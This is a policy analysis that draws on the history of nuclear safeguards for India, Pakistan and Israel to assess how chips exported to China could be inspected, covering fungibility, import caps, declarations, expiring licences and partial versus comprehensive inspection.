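Tellis also answered critics who thought that selling India fuel would break the NPT, which forbids its members to assist a state without nuclear weapons "in any way" to make them. He replied that all trade frees resources to some degree. Selling India oil would also reduce India's need for uranium, and nobody thought oil sales illegal. This answers the legal objection well, since the treaty expressly allows supply under safeguards. It is less helpful as policy advice, because oil does not replace domestic uranium tonne for tonne, whereas imported uranium very nearly does, and imported chips replace domestic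 ones in the same way.

### What happened to India's uranium and plutonium

The shortage lasted longer than Tellis expected. In December 2012 the Indian government told the lower house of parliament, the Lok Sabha (2012), that ten power reactors were running at reduced power because they could not get enough domestic uranium. Nine inspected reactors were using imported fuel.

Two of those nine, the old American reactors at Tarapur, had always depended on foreign fuel. Without imports, the other seven would have needed Indian uranium. At the critics' rate of 32 tonnes for every 220 megawatts, the imports freed about 220 tonnes a year. But the government still could not fully supply its other power stations, so much of the freed uranium probably went into making electricity.

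The ten short-supplied reactors included the eight that India kept outside inspection. By the critics' figures, each extra tonne of uranium burned in these eight would leave about 3.7 kilograms of reactor-grade plutonium in the spent fuel, so an extra 100 tonnes a year would add some 370 kilograms. India would have to reprocess the fuel to use the plutonium, but the plutonium would be outside safeguards and would exist partly because of the imports.

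Later estimates show little sign of the rapid growth in weapons-grade plutonium that the critics feared. Rajaraman's *Estimates of India's Fissile Material Stocks* (2008) gives an estimate from soon after the deal, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *India Nuclear Overview* gives one from about 2019. *Countries*, by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, gives a more recent one.

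| Source | Date of estimate | Weapons-grade plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Mian and colleagues | 2006 | About 500 |
| Rajaraman | Start of 2008 | 648, including 97 in fuel still cooling |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative | About 2019 | 430–730 |
| International Panel on Fissile Materials | About 2024 | 540–860 |

One power reactor making 150 kilograms of plutonium a year would have added 1,500 kilograms in a decade, far more than the highest of these totals. India's arsenal has grown to about 170 warheads, but India could have made most of them from plutonium it already had in 2008.

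This evidence is weaker than it looks, because outside analysts calculate India's plutonium from what they believe about each reactor rather than measuring it. In the panel's estimate, all the weapons-grade material comes from CIRUS and Dhruva. If India had quietly used a power reactor as well, the estimate would leave out that plutonium. The Institute for Science and International Security (2015) thought that power reactors had supplied a smaller amount of the plutonium in India's weapons. In 2006 an interviewer asked Anil Kakodkar, India's atomic energy chief, whether the weapons programme needed more plutonium than CIRUS and Dhruva could make. He replied, "Yes, very clearly. Not from civilian reactors, but from power reactors."

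Rajaraman, who had helped write the critics' paper, later found the argument about freed uranium "not completely convincing". He expected production of weapons-grade plutonium to rise from 32 to 167 kilograms a year once India's fast breeder reactor was working, but that increase did not depend on imports. The breeder would make its plutonium from depleted uranium, which India had plenty of, and the Dhruva reactor needed only about 21 tonnes of fuel a year. The deal could have prevented the increase only by putting the breeder under safeguards.

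The breeder fell many years behind schedule, which largely explains why the increase has not appeared in the estimates. South Asian Voices (2026) still puts its potential at 140 kilograms a year and reports Pakistani fears that five such reactors could make 700. A supplier that worried only about the domestic uranium its own supplies freed would have overlooked the larger source.

### How many chips China makes and imports

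The AI counterpart of the breeder reactor is a domestic chip industry, and China has the largest one outside the American supply chain. Neither Huawei nor the Chinese government publishes full production figures. In June 2025, the head of BIS told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. That September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of one model, the 910C, in 2026. Bloomberg's figure is a planned total, and the two figures may not measure output in the same way.

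Domestic chips have been taking over the Chinese market. Huawei's Eric Xu said in autumn 2026 that Ascend chips now outsold Nvidia's there (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026), though the company conceded that Nvidia's share was hard to establish. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese designer, are set to dominate sales of chips for AI servers. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect domestic chips to leave very little for foreign companies.

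Imports were recently much larger. Analysts estimated that Nvidia sold China about a million H20s in 2024, though in total processing performance (TPP) these equal only about 150,000 H200s.

The H200 would free more domestic chips per unit. Hart (2026), in *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift*, gives a rough estimate that a 910C runs language models 60 to 70 percent as fast as Nvidia's H100. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 and more memory, so it could replace at least one and a half 910Cs. If China imported 400,000 H200s, the number in the earlier example of the American cap, and its civilian demand stayed fixed, it could release

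400,000 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 615,000

910Cs. That is about as many as Huawei reportedly planned to make in all of 2026.

### What makes the effect larger or smaller

Civilian demand in China is not fixed, however. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei admitted at its September 2026 conference that supply could not keep up with demand. Companies that have been waiting for chips would use many of the imports for new work while keeping their old chips. If 70 percent of the H200s' capacity went to new work, the imports would free about 185,000 910Cs instead of 615,000.

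India's nuclear industry shows how much civilian demand can grow. In 2006, India needed about 475 tonnes of domestic uranium. In 2025, according to STRIVE India, it needed about 1,884 tonnes of uranium and imported roughly 70 percent of it. The figures are not fully comparable, since the later one appears to include reactors that always ran on foreign fuel, but most of the imported uranium must have supported new demand.

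Scarcity also makes each freed chip more valuable to the military, which gains nothing from freed chips if it can already order as many domestic ones as it likes. When domestic chips are scarce, the government has to choose between its army and its companies, and imports let it give the army more while leaving companies less short. But if the government always supplies the army first, the army would already have those chips. Imports would then help the companies that had gone short, much as foreign uranium helped India's power stations.

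How much imports help also depends on how much computing the hidden activity needs. The very large 2024 training run in the earlier examples took 16,000 chips for about 72 days. If the 910C were also about two-thirds as fast at training, China would need some 25,000 of them for the same run, or 4 percent of the reported production plan for 2026. It could set these aside without importing anything, which resembles Tellis's point about the two small weapons reactors. Imports would make more difference to an unchecked programme that needed a large share of the country's computing power.

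In a country with no chip industry, imports can free only the uninspected chips it already has, which might be older foreign chips bought before the supplier introduced inspection. If the country has 10 such chips in civilian use and imports 50 inspected ones, the military can gain at most 10. The country might still use those 10 for something dangerous, but the supplier can estimate the limit from past sales.

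Software can limit this effect. Developers have written most AI programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and need time to adapt them to Huawei's chips. A company can therefore move work to imported Nvidia chips fairly easily, but an army whose own programs need CUDA will have less use for the Huawei chips that the company frees up. This obstacle may not last, because Huawei wants its chips to run every AI model, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Chips become more fungible as it gets easier to move programs between different makers' chips.

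Electricity is another limit. Suppose the state in the opening example has power for only 110 units. Its companies still use 70 after the imports, so the military can run only 40 units instead of 80. Newer foreign chips usually use less electricity per calculation, so importing them would free some power as well as domestic chips. Electricity is also less likely to be the limit in China, which adds more generating capacity each year than any other country.

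### Limiting the number of imports

The simplest remedy is to sell fewer chips. If the supplier in the opening example sold 10 units instead of 50, the military could gain no more than 10. The supplier can enforce this limit without inspecting any domestic chips.

A useful cap would depend on how many domestic chips the imports could free and how much the military could do with them. The American cap on H200s is instead based on sales to American customers. Any cap fails if another supplier sells the remaining chips without inspection. A cap also works against the purpose of the sale, because a supplier that sells 10 units gets the right to inspect only those 10 and has less to withhold if something goes wrong.

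The supplier could try to sell only as many chips as the country needs for new civilian work, but it would have to know what companies were already doing on domestic chips. Inspectors could learn a little from the customer records of the data centre that received the imports. If a customer had just moved a service from Huawei chips, the inspectors could ask what had happened to those chips, but under item-specific inspection nobody would have to answer.

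### Inspecting the buyer's other chips

The supplier could instead require the buyer to open all its data centres to inspectors, including those with domestic chips. Suppose a cloud company owns 40 of the 70 domestic units in civilian use and imports 50 more. Inspectors would then check all 90 units and would notice if the company gave its old chips to the army.

The government could get around this condition without moving any chip out of an inspected building. It could choose a different buyer, such as a newly founded company with no domestic chips. That company could import all 50 units and take over customers from older companies, which would then have chips to spare. Or the cloud company could keep its 40 units but cancel its next order from Huawei, leaving the factory free to sell those chips to the army.

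To prevent this, the supplier would have to extend the condition from the buyer to its competitors, and then to new orders from the chip factories. Each extension would bring more of the country's domestic computing under inspection.

### Declaring domestic chips

A supplier could also ask the government to declare how many chips the country has made and how they are divided between civilian and military users. In the opening example, the declaration would show military use rising from 30 units to 80 after the imports. The supplier could make further sales conditional on military use staying at 30 units.

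Kimball described similar proposals for India. The Senate rejected an amendment by Senator Russell Feingold that would have required the president to determine, before trade went ahead, that American help would not facilitate or encourage an increase in India's production of bomb material. Other proposals would have allowed wider trade only if India stopped that production. Either condition would have addressed fungibility directly, because it concerned the amount of weapons material rather than the origin of the uranium. But to verify it, inspectors would have needed information about the military plants that India had kept closed to them.

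Inspectors could check a country's declaration of its chips without entering military sites. They could count the chips that leave the country's factories and those in civilian data centres, and subtract. If the factories had made 100 chips and inspectors found 70 in civilian use, the military could have no more than 30. The result would be less certain in practice, because chips wear out and smugglers bring in others. But an unexplained rise in the remainder would be a sign to the supplier that the imports might be freeing domestic chips for the military.

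For this method to work, inspectors would need the production records of every chip factory and access to every civilian data centre, or at least to a random sample drawn from a complete list. If the government left a factory off its declaration, the calculation would understate what the military could have, so inspectors would also need a way to look for undeclared factories. Comprehensive safeguards have similar requirements for nuclear material.

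## Why a state would accept inspection, and what follows a breach or a cut-off

A supplier learns more when inspection extends to a country's own factories and data centres, but the government also has more reason to refuse. Inspecting only imports is much less intrusive. India, Pakistan and Israel accepted this for nuclear imports while rejecting comprehensive safeguards, and their reasons suggest which governments might accept inspection of imported chips.

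### What India, Pakistan and Israel gained

In the early 1960s India wanted large power reactors but could not yet build them. Its 1963 agreement with the United States provided two reactors at Tarapur, a cheap loan to pay for them and a promise of enriched fuel for 30 years.

India gained more in 2008. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which the main exporting countries agree on common rules, normally requires buyers without recognised nuclear-weapon status to accept comprehensive safeguards. It exempted India that September, which let India import uranium and reactors while keeping its weapons. The IAEA's *An Agreement with the Government of India for the Application of Safeguards* (2008) describes access to the international fuel market as "an essential basis" of India's consent. Under paragraph 13, India also did not have to declare its civilian facilities until it had decided for itself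 that the right conditions were in place, so it could wait for trade to begin before placing more reactors under inspection.

Pakistan acquired all its nuclear power stations under inspection, with loans from Canada and later China. The stations now supply about a sixth of its electricity. Israel gained the least: the small Soreq research reactor, its fuel and some training. But it gave up almost nothing by accepting inspection there.

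The three governments could tolerate these inspections mainly because inspectors stayed away from the weapons plants. Paragraph 5 of India's agreement forbids the IAEA to "hinder or otherwise interfere with" India's use of anything India developed independently. Inspection of imports was also easier to defend at home. Indian governments objected to the NPT because it lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else, but they could accept inspectors at an imported reactor as a condition of purchase without accepting that distinction.

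None of the three had to choose between imports and weapons. A chip supplier could make a similarly attractive offer only if it placed no conditions on the buyer's domestic chips.

### What a chip buyer would weigh

The best reason to accept inspection is that the alternatives are slower, scarcer or more expensive. Prices on China's unofficial market give a rough idea of how much this matters. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that by the end of October sellers wanted more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. A company that needed 10,000 chips would have to buy 1,250 servers. If it could buy them legally at the old price of about 2 million yuan, it would save

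1,250 × (6 − 2) million = 5 billion yuan,

or roughly $750 million. Inspection could cost the company up to that much, in money, delay and lost secrecy, before smuggled chips became the better deal. The real margin is probably smaller, because legal prices may have risen too.

Importing chips under inspection has other drawbacks for a government. Every imported chip may take a sale from a domestic manufacturer that the government wants to build up. Inspectors who count chips and read logs also learn how much computing power the country has, where it is and who uses it. Officials may also suspect that the chips transmit more information than the supplier admits.

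Smugglers offer chips without inspection, and sometimes those chips are better than the ones a buyer can get legally. The same article puts the price of a server with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which American rules keep out of China, at more than 20 million yuan. A rival supplier such as Huawei might openly sell chips abroad without inspection, although it cannot yet meet demand in China.

Governments with fewer alternatives have been more willing to accept conditions. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates have no comparable chip industry, and companies in both countries agreed to American security and reporting requirements to buy tens of thousands of chips.

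### China's response to the H20 and the H200

In July 2025 the United States decided to let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 chip to China, which it had blocked in April. On 31 July China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip and to hand over documents. A backdoor is a hidden function that gives an outsider access or control. The regulator cited calls in Congress for location tracking in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely.

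Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no evidence of any. Chinese officials still discouraged companies from buying the H20 in the following weeks. The Chip Security Act was only a bill at the time, but its proposal for location checks was enough to give the Chinese government a public reason for suspicion. That suspicion may not have been the main reason for discouraging purchases, since doing so also helped Huawei.

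The H200 is a better test of what China will accept, because Chinese companies badly want it. President Trump agreed to the sales in December 2025, and BIS relaxed its licensing policy in January. In May Nvidia still had no revenue from the sales. According to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek in July that they could buy limited numbers if they explained how many they needed and why. The total might be below 200,000. The Chinese government was worried about its domestic chip industry and cybersecurity. Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought it wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" and still aimed for self-sufficiency.

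By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, although the United States had cleared them to buy up to 100,000 each. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) adds that the Chinese government wanted the companies to keep the hardware outside the mainland. In early November, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter.

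Nvidia then stopped shipping. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors on 17 November that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the previous quarter and had no current plans to send more. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Kress did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent. At $25,000 a chip, $2.4 billion buys only 96,000 chips, far fewer than the reported stockpile of 600,000, so either Nvidia had not yet sold most of the stockpile or the sources overstated its size.

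The Chinese government did all this even though the American terms did not give inspectors the right to enter Chinese data centres. China might therefore still refuse an offer that left out inspection, and adding inspection would give Chinese officials who favour domestic chips another argument.

Chinese companies have been much more willing to use foreign-controlled chips in other countries. *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented overseas data centres would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7 percent. A company that rents chips in Malaysia already lets someone else hold the hardware and access logs, so inspection there would give outsiders less new information than inspection in Shanghai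 would.

The Chinese government still objects when the United States sets the terms. After BIS announced its remote-access rule in November 2026, Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026) quoted a Chinese spokesman who called the measures "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry promised to "do what is necessary" to protect China's rights. An international inspectorate might avoid the complaint about jurisdiction, but it would not remove the worry about depending on American chips.

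### Burga's proposal for more secure chips

In a proposal published by rebuilding.tech, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress suggests letting companies import more chips without a licence if the chips are secure. An exemption in the AI Diffusion Rule let companies in many countries each import up to 1,700 H100-class chips a year without a licence. Burga would lower that limit to 200 in countries where smuggling is a concern, including India, Malaysia and Singapore. A company there could still import up to 1,700 if BIS had certified the chip model as highly secure.

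A chip would need at least one of two features to earn the certificate. The first would let the exporter and BIS check regularly, perhaps every month, that the chip had not moved to a forbidden country. The second would make the chip much less useful for forbidden work, for example by slowing its connections to other chips when its operating licence lapsed. The features would also have to resist tampering or reveal it.

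The difference between 200 and 1,700 chips per company matters because the old exemption had no national limit. Ten shell companies could together import 17,000 chips under the higher limit, slightly more than the 16,000 in the earlier training example. Under the lower limit they could import 2,000, which would take more than a year and a half to do the same training run.

Chip companies would have a commercial reason to develop secure chips, which would sell in larger numbers. Burga cites a 2016 American rule that eased controls on sensitive data if companies encrypted it well. The large American cloud providers now offer services that meet that standard.

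Burga would not extend the offer to China or Russia, because a determined government might defeat any of the features. This limits the offer's use as a model for states that reject comprehensive obligations. It might suit India or a Gulf state, whose governments want access to American chips and have less reason to tamper with them in a laboratory. BIS would also have to write a new exemption to replace the one in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule.

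### Two nuclear cut-offs

If inspectors find a breach of a safeguards agreement, they report it to the IAEA's Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board then calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports it to the UN Security Council. It has done this with Iraq, North Korea and Iran, among others, all of which had comprehensive agreements. The Board has never found India, Pakistan or Israel in breach of an item-specific agreement, so the best evidence of what a supplier can do to a state with that kind of agreement comes from two disputes over supply.

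#### Tarapur

In March 1978 the United States passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which required comprehensive safeguards in any state without recognised nuclear-weapon status that wanted American reactors or fuel. The requirement took effect after a grace period of about two years and covered states with existing contracts. India refused, arguing that the United States had promised fuel for Tarapur until 1993 and could not add a condition halfway through.

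In 1980 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to license two more shipments of fuel for India's Tarapur plant. President Carter overruled the Commission, and the Senate upheld his decision by two votes. But Congress was unlikely to approve fuel indefinitely, and India warned that if the United States broke the contract, it would no longer consider itself bound by it. India might then end inspection at Tarapur and reprocess the spent fuel, which contained a large amount of plutonium.

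The United States and India settled their dispute over fuel for the Tarapur plant in 1982 by agreeing that France would supply the fuel instead, and inspection continued. When the 1963 agreement expired in 1993, India kept the plant under safeguards and signed a new agreement with the IAEA the next year. China and Russia later supplied fuel too.

The United States had meant to use fuel supplies to get India to accept wider inspection. Instead it helped India find another supplier, partly to preserve the existing inspections, because India could by then threaten to deny inspectors access to the spent fuel. The safeguards agreement with the IAEA did not make inspection depend on American deliveries, but the American government was evidently unwilling to rely on the agreement alone.

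#### Karachi

After India's 1974 nuclear test, Canada tightened its export policy, and in December 1976 it announced that it would supply only states that had joined the NPT or accepted comprehensive safeguards. Pakistan did neither, so Canada stopped sending fuel, heavy water and spare parts for the KANUPP reactor and withdrew its technical help.

The KANUPP reactor kept running after Canada stopped supplying it, because Pakistani engineers made spare parts and, from about 1980, fuel. But the loss of Canadian supply reduced its output, and over its life the plant generated less than a third of the electricity it could have produced at full power. Inspection continued because Pakistan's agreement with the IAEA covered the reactor whether or not Canada still supplied it, though the fuel was harder to verify without Canadian shipping records.

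The suppliers cut off deliveries because India had tested a device made with plutonium from an uninspected reactor, and because India and Pakistan refused wider inspection. Neither cut-off followed a finding that safeguarded material was missing. If a supplier may stop deliveries to a buyer with a perfect inspection record, the buyer has less to lose by breaking an item-specific agreement. A chip supplier could reduce this problem by stating in advance which conduct would lead to a cut-off and continuing supply otherwise, but a later legislature could change the terms, as Congress did in 1978.

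### India's "corrective measures"

After Tarapur, India wanted protection against another cut-off. In the 2008 agreement, it obtained a reference to foreign support for a strategic fuel reserve to last the lifetime of its reactors, and a statement that it could take "corrective measures to ensure uninterrupted operation of its civilian nuclear reactors" if foreign supplies stopped.

Nobody defined these measures. They might include drawing on India's reserve, buying fuel from another country or using Indian uranium. None of these would affect inspection, and Indian uranium would come under safeguards when it entered an inspected reactor. Critics feared that India might instead claim a right to remove the reactor from safeguards.

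Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, rejected that interpretation before the Board approved the agreement. He told the Board that safeguards could end only as the agreement provided, and that the preamble, which contains the clause, gave background. The main text supports his reading, since India cannot remove a listed facility without the IAEA's agreement. Paragraph 52 also requires India to report without delay if another party's breach of a supply arrangement disrupts a listed facility. India would have little reason to file that report if the disruption had already released it from inspection.

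Critics could reply that under treaty law a preamble is part of the context for interpreting an agreement, and that paragraph 10 preserves India's other rights under international law. India could try to use both points to argue for ending inspection. Opposition parties in India complained instead that a promise only in the preamble gave the country no real protection.

ElBaradei's interpretation seems better, because the clause concerns keeping reactors running and expelling inspectors would not supply fuel. But no major cut-off has tested it since 2008. If India did expel the inspectors, the Board could report a breach but could not restore their access.

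A chip agreement should specify whether inspection continues after the supplier stops deliveries. It could require inspection for as long as the state uses the supplied chips. A buyer familiar with Tarapur would probably ask for something in return, such as a guaranteed supply of spare parts unless an independent body found a breach.

### What a supplier can withhold after delivery

Tarapur's reactors needed new fuel assemblies every year or so, and a reactor of KANUPP's type needs them almost continuously. Suppliers therefore had some influence for as long as a plant ran, although the cut-offs worked slowly and other suppliers or domestic factories could provide fuel instead.

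A chip needs only electricity, cooling and some maintenance to keep running. If 9 percent of a cluster's chips failed each year and the owner could not replace them, about 75 percent would still work after three years and 62 percent after five. The owner could also repair broken servers with parts from others. Without the manufacturer's updates, the cluster's software would gradually become outdated, but existing programs would still run. The supplier's main threat is to refuse the next generation of chips, which matters only if the buyer expects to need them and cannot get equivalents.

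Suppose inspectors discover on day 30 of a 72-day training run that the model is forbidden. If the customer is renting the chips, the provider can close the account that day, with about 42 percent of the training complete. The customer may have downloaded a copy of the partly trained model, but will need other chips to finish training it. If the customer owns the chips, the supplier can cancel future orders, but the run can still finish six weeks later.

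The buyer may also be able to punish the supplier. China makes 99 percent of the world's low-purity gallium, a metal used in some chips and military equipment. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium and other critical minerals to the United States in response to wider chip controls. It suspended the ban a year later and extended the suspension on 24 November 2026, days after the remote-access rule took effect. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told Bloomberg that China "retains a re-escalation switch" if the next American measure goes further. India and Pakistan had nothing comparable to use against the United States and Canada. An American government that found a Chinese breach would have to decide whether enforcement was worth another dispute over minerals.

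### Switching chips off from a distance

Suppliers could have more influence over delivered chips if each chip needed a licence that expires. The licence would be a digital message signed by the supplier, which the chip would check. If the chip did not receive a new one in time, it would stop or run slowly. It would then depend on the supplier's renewals much as a reactor depends on fresh fuel. The chip would not need an internet connection, since the owner could load the message by hand.

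The length of the licence determines how much a state could still compute after the supplier refused to renew it. In the worst case, the supplier discovers the breach just after issuing a new licence. For the cluster that completes a very large 2024 training run in 72 days, the results would be:

| Length of licence | Share of the run the cluster could still complete |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 10% |
| 30 days | 42% |
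| 72 days or more | 100% |

Annual licences would therefore be almost useless against a run of this size. Weekly ones would be effective, but a hospital or bank that depended on the chips would lose its service within days if a renewal failed.

An attacker who stole the signing key could issue unlimited licences, and one who blocked renewals could disable a country's data centres. David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, argued in August 2025 that built-in kill switches would be a gift to hackers. A government that owned the chips might also be able to remove the check, which is one reason Burga excludes China and Russia.

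Even a perfectly secure shutdown switch could lead a buyer to reject the offer. The Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia over an alleged shutdown function that Nvidia denied existed, so the Chinese government would be very unlikely to accept a real one. Other buyers would remember that the United States stopped supplying fuel for Tarapur because of a new law, although inspectors had reported no diversion from the plant. India responded by asking for a lifetime reserve of fuel. The equivalent for chips would be a stock of licences issued in advance, and a buyer that held several years' worth could ignore a refusal to renew.

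A supplier could make the switch less threatening by giving the key to an international body, which would renew every licence unless it found a breach. The supplier could also have an expired licence slow the connections between chips instead of shutting the chips down. The owner could then still run existing services, most of which need only small groups of chips, but could not train a large model efficiently. A Gulf state with no other source of advanced chips might accept these terms.

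In China's case, renting out computing is a more realistic way to get the same control. The provider can end access without any special function in the chip, and Chinese companies were already renting on a large scale before the November rule. They accepted the risk of losing access to data centres abroad, but they might not accept it for computing that the whole country depended on.

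## Whether partial inspection helps or hinders a comprehensive agreement

A deal between a supplier and a non-party state to inspect rented or imported chips could be a mistake if it makes a comprehensive agreement less likely. Nuclear suppliers have changed their minds twice about whether to accept partial inspection. For about three decades they sold reactors and fuel to states that accepted only item-specific safeguards. In 1992 they agreed to stop, and in 2008 they made an exception for India.

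### Why a limited system might grow

The argument for starting with partial inspection has four premises:

1. Inspectors learn at a few sites how to inspect many.
2. Governments get used to limited inspection and then accept more.
3. A limited system is easy to widen when governments want a stronger one.
4. Until then, some knowledge of a state's activities is better than none.

The IAEA learned from its early work. When the NPT came into force, the Agency already had trained inspectors and working procedures, so the treaty could expand the role of an existing body.

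Governments' attitudes also changed. Baker cites a history of the negotiations, according to which states would not accept more ambitious safeguards until they had more experience with the existing ones. In the early years they would have considered unannounced inspections "inadmissible infractions of national sovereignty", but the IAEA now relies on them. The United States and the Soviet Union likewise inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before they allowed inspections of long-range ones.

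After the discovery of Iraq's weapons programme in 1991, the IAEA found that its comprehensive agreements already allowed it to take environmental samples and demand design information earlier, and it began to do both. Gaining access to more places was harder because it required additional protocols, which each state had to ratify, and some states still have none. Baker thinks the original agreements left too little room for change, and wants inspectors in an initial AI system to have flexible powers.

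Comprehensive inspection spread mainly among states that joined the NPT. India, Pakistan and Israel have not accepted it despite decades of partial inspection, and India opened eight more reactors to inspection only in exchange for trade. Partial inspection can therefore prepare an inspectorate for a comprehensive agreement without making the inspected state more willing to join.

The value of a partial inspection depends on how people use its findings. A finding that 50,000 chips remained in permitted use helps a neighbouring government that understands what the inspectors did not see. It does harm if ministers quote it as proof that the whole country is complying.

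### Why it might get in the way

Opponents of partial inspection rely on different premises:

1. The state wants the supplied items enough to accept comprehensive inspection if it cannot get them otherwise.
2. A supplier that asks for less gives up the chance to insist.
3. Suppliers can all keep to the stricter terms.
4. States that accepted comprehensive inspection will resent a non-party state getting the same goods without it, and will resist further obligations.

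They add that open trade with a state makes its uninspected programme look acceptable.

Whether partial inspection helps or hinders a comprehensive agreement depends largely on what the state would do if suppliers refused to sell chips on those terms. If it would rather go without the chips than open its other data centres to inspection, a refusal leaves the supplier with no inspection rights and the state no closer to joining a comprehensive agreement.

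### From the NPT to the 1992 supply condition

The NPT did not end item-specific supply. It forbids members to provide nuclear material or specialised equipment to a state without recognised nuclear weapons unless the material involved is under safeguards. A group of suppliers called the Zangger Committee met from 1971 to decide what this required. A conference paper from the United Nations (2000) lists the committee's three conditions for exports to a state outside the treaty:

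- the state must not use the material, or material produced in the facility concerned, for nuclear explosives
- the material and equipment must be under IAEA safeguards
- the state must not re-export them to another non-party state unless that state accepts safeguards on them

These conditions don't cover the buyer's other facilities, so a state outside the NPT could import a reactor and open less of its nuclear program to inspection than an NPT member without nuclear weapons had to. In 2005, the committee was still discussing whether to require comprehensive safeguards (United Nations, 2005).

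Despite these terms, well over a hundred states joined the NPT before 1992. Most had no weapons programme to protect, so they gave up little by accepting comprehensive safeguards. The chance to buy reactors on easier terms may have mattered more to the few states that wanted to keep a weapons option.

The United States failed to persuade other suppliers to require comprehensive safeguards in the 1970s. It then adopted the requirement alone in its 1978 law, and India found other suppliers. Other suppliers' views had shifted by the early 1990s. Britain, France, Belgium and Switzerland had each adopted the requirement before it became common policy, according to a summary of British diplomatic notes in Nonproarchive's *Page 4 from FCO 177-96* (2023).

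The Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed in Warsaw on 3 April 1992 to make comprehensive safeguards a condition for "all significant, new nuclear exports to non-nuclear weapon states" (*1992 Public statement Warsaw*, 1992). Twenty-seven countries took part, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1992). The policy exempted contracts that suppliers had already signed and allowed exceptional sales needed to keep an inspected plant safe.

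It is hard to show that this condition led any country to accept comprehensive safeguards. South Africa, Argentina and Brazil all ran uninspected nuclear plants in the 1980s, but South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991, and Argentina and Brazil accepted comprehensive safeguards that December, all before the Warsaw meeting. Earlier refusals by individual suppliers may have influenced them, and so may political change at home, including the return of civilian government in Argentina and Brazil.

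India is a clearer test because it was subject to the 1992 condition for 16 years. Weiss (2010) writes in *India and the NPT* that the loss of nuclear trade, which began well before 1992, significantly slowed India's nuclear power programme. India still refused comprehensive safeguards and tested five more nuclear devices in 1998. Pakistan and Israel did not join the NPT either. The opponents' first premise was false for these three states, which did not consider access to imports worth giving up their weapons programmes.

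### The exemption for India

The Nuclear Suppliers Group reversed its policy for India at a special meeting in Vienna in September 2008. Its *NSG Public Statement* (2008) records that members adopted an American draft by consensus.

The exemption was based on several Indian commitments, including separating civilian facilities from military ones, signing an additional protocol and not passing on enrichment or reprocessing technology, according to Nonproarchive's *India NSG Exemption* (2008). The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) also lists a continued voluntary halt to nuclear tests and a readiness to work towards a treaty banning the production of weapons material. India did not have to stop producing such material in the meantime. The waiver made no direct reference to what would happen if India tested again, according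 to Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008).

#### The defence

Defenders of the exemption thought refusing to trade with India had stopped working. One aim of an American draft from March 2006, reproduced in *Comparison of the NSG drafts and what is it for India* (2008), was to find ways to "affect positively the conduct of those outside the Treaty". On this view, India would not give up its weapons, but suppliers could still get something useful from it, such as stricter export controls and more inspected reactors.

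India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, presented the decision as recognition of good behaviour. In *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2008), he welcomed the end of the "technology denial regime" and cited India's "impeccable non-proliferation credentials". Many Canadians would have disputed the word "impeccable" after India's 1974 nuclear test, but India did have a good record of not selling weapons technology to others.

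Some American supporters also claimed that the deal capped India's weapons programme, because it discouraged tests, closed the CIRUS reactor and put more plants under inspection. Weiss replied that India could still test whenever it wished, no longer needed CIRUS for plutonium and had kept all its breeder reactors outside safeguards. He was right that the deal did not cap the programme, since India could lawfully keep adding to its stock of weapons material.

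#### The attack

The Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) called the decision "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions" that would weaken the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the NPT. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom said the decision broke the NPT's rules and that the United States had strongly pressured six governments that opposed it.

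The legal complaint is doubtful, because the treaty's text requires safeguards only on what members supply. But NPT members had agreed at their 1995 conference that new supply deals should require comprehensive safeguards. The exemption went against that political commitment, and a state that had opened all its plants could fairly ask what it had gained. Weiss quotes a 2007 editorial in *The Times of India* that made the point from the other side, saying "someone has decided to let India have its cake and eat it too".

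#### What followed

The exemption did not cause mass withdrawals from the NPT. WILPF counted 189 parties in 2008, and there were 191 by the 2026 review conference. But membership is a poor measure of damage, because a government can stay in the treaty and still refuse new obligations such as an additional protocol.

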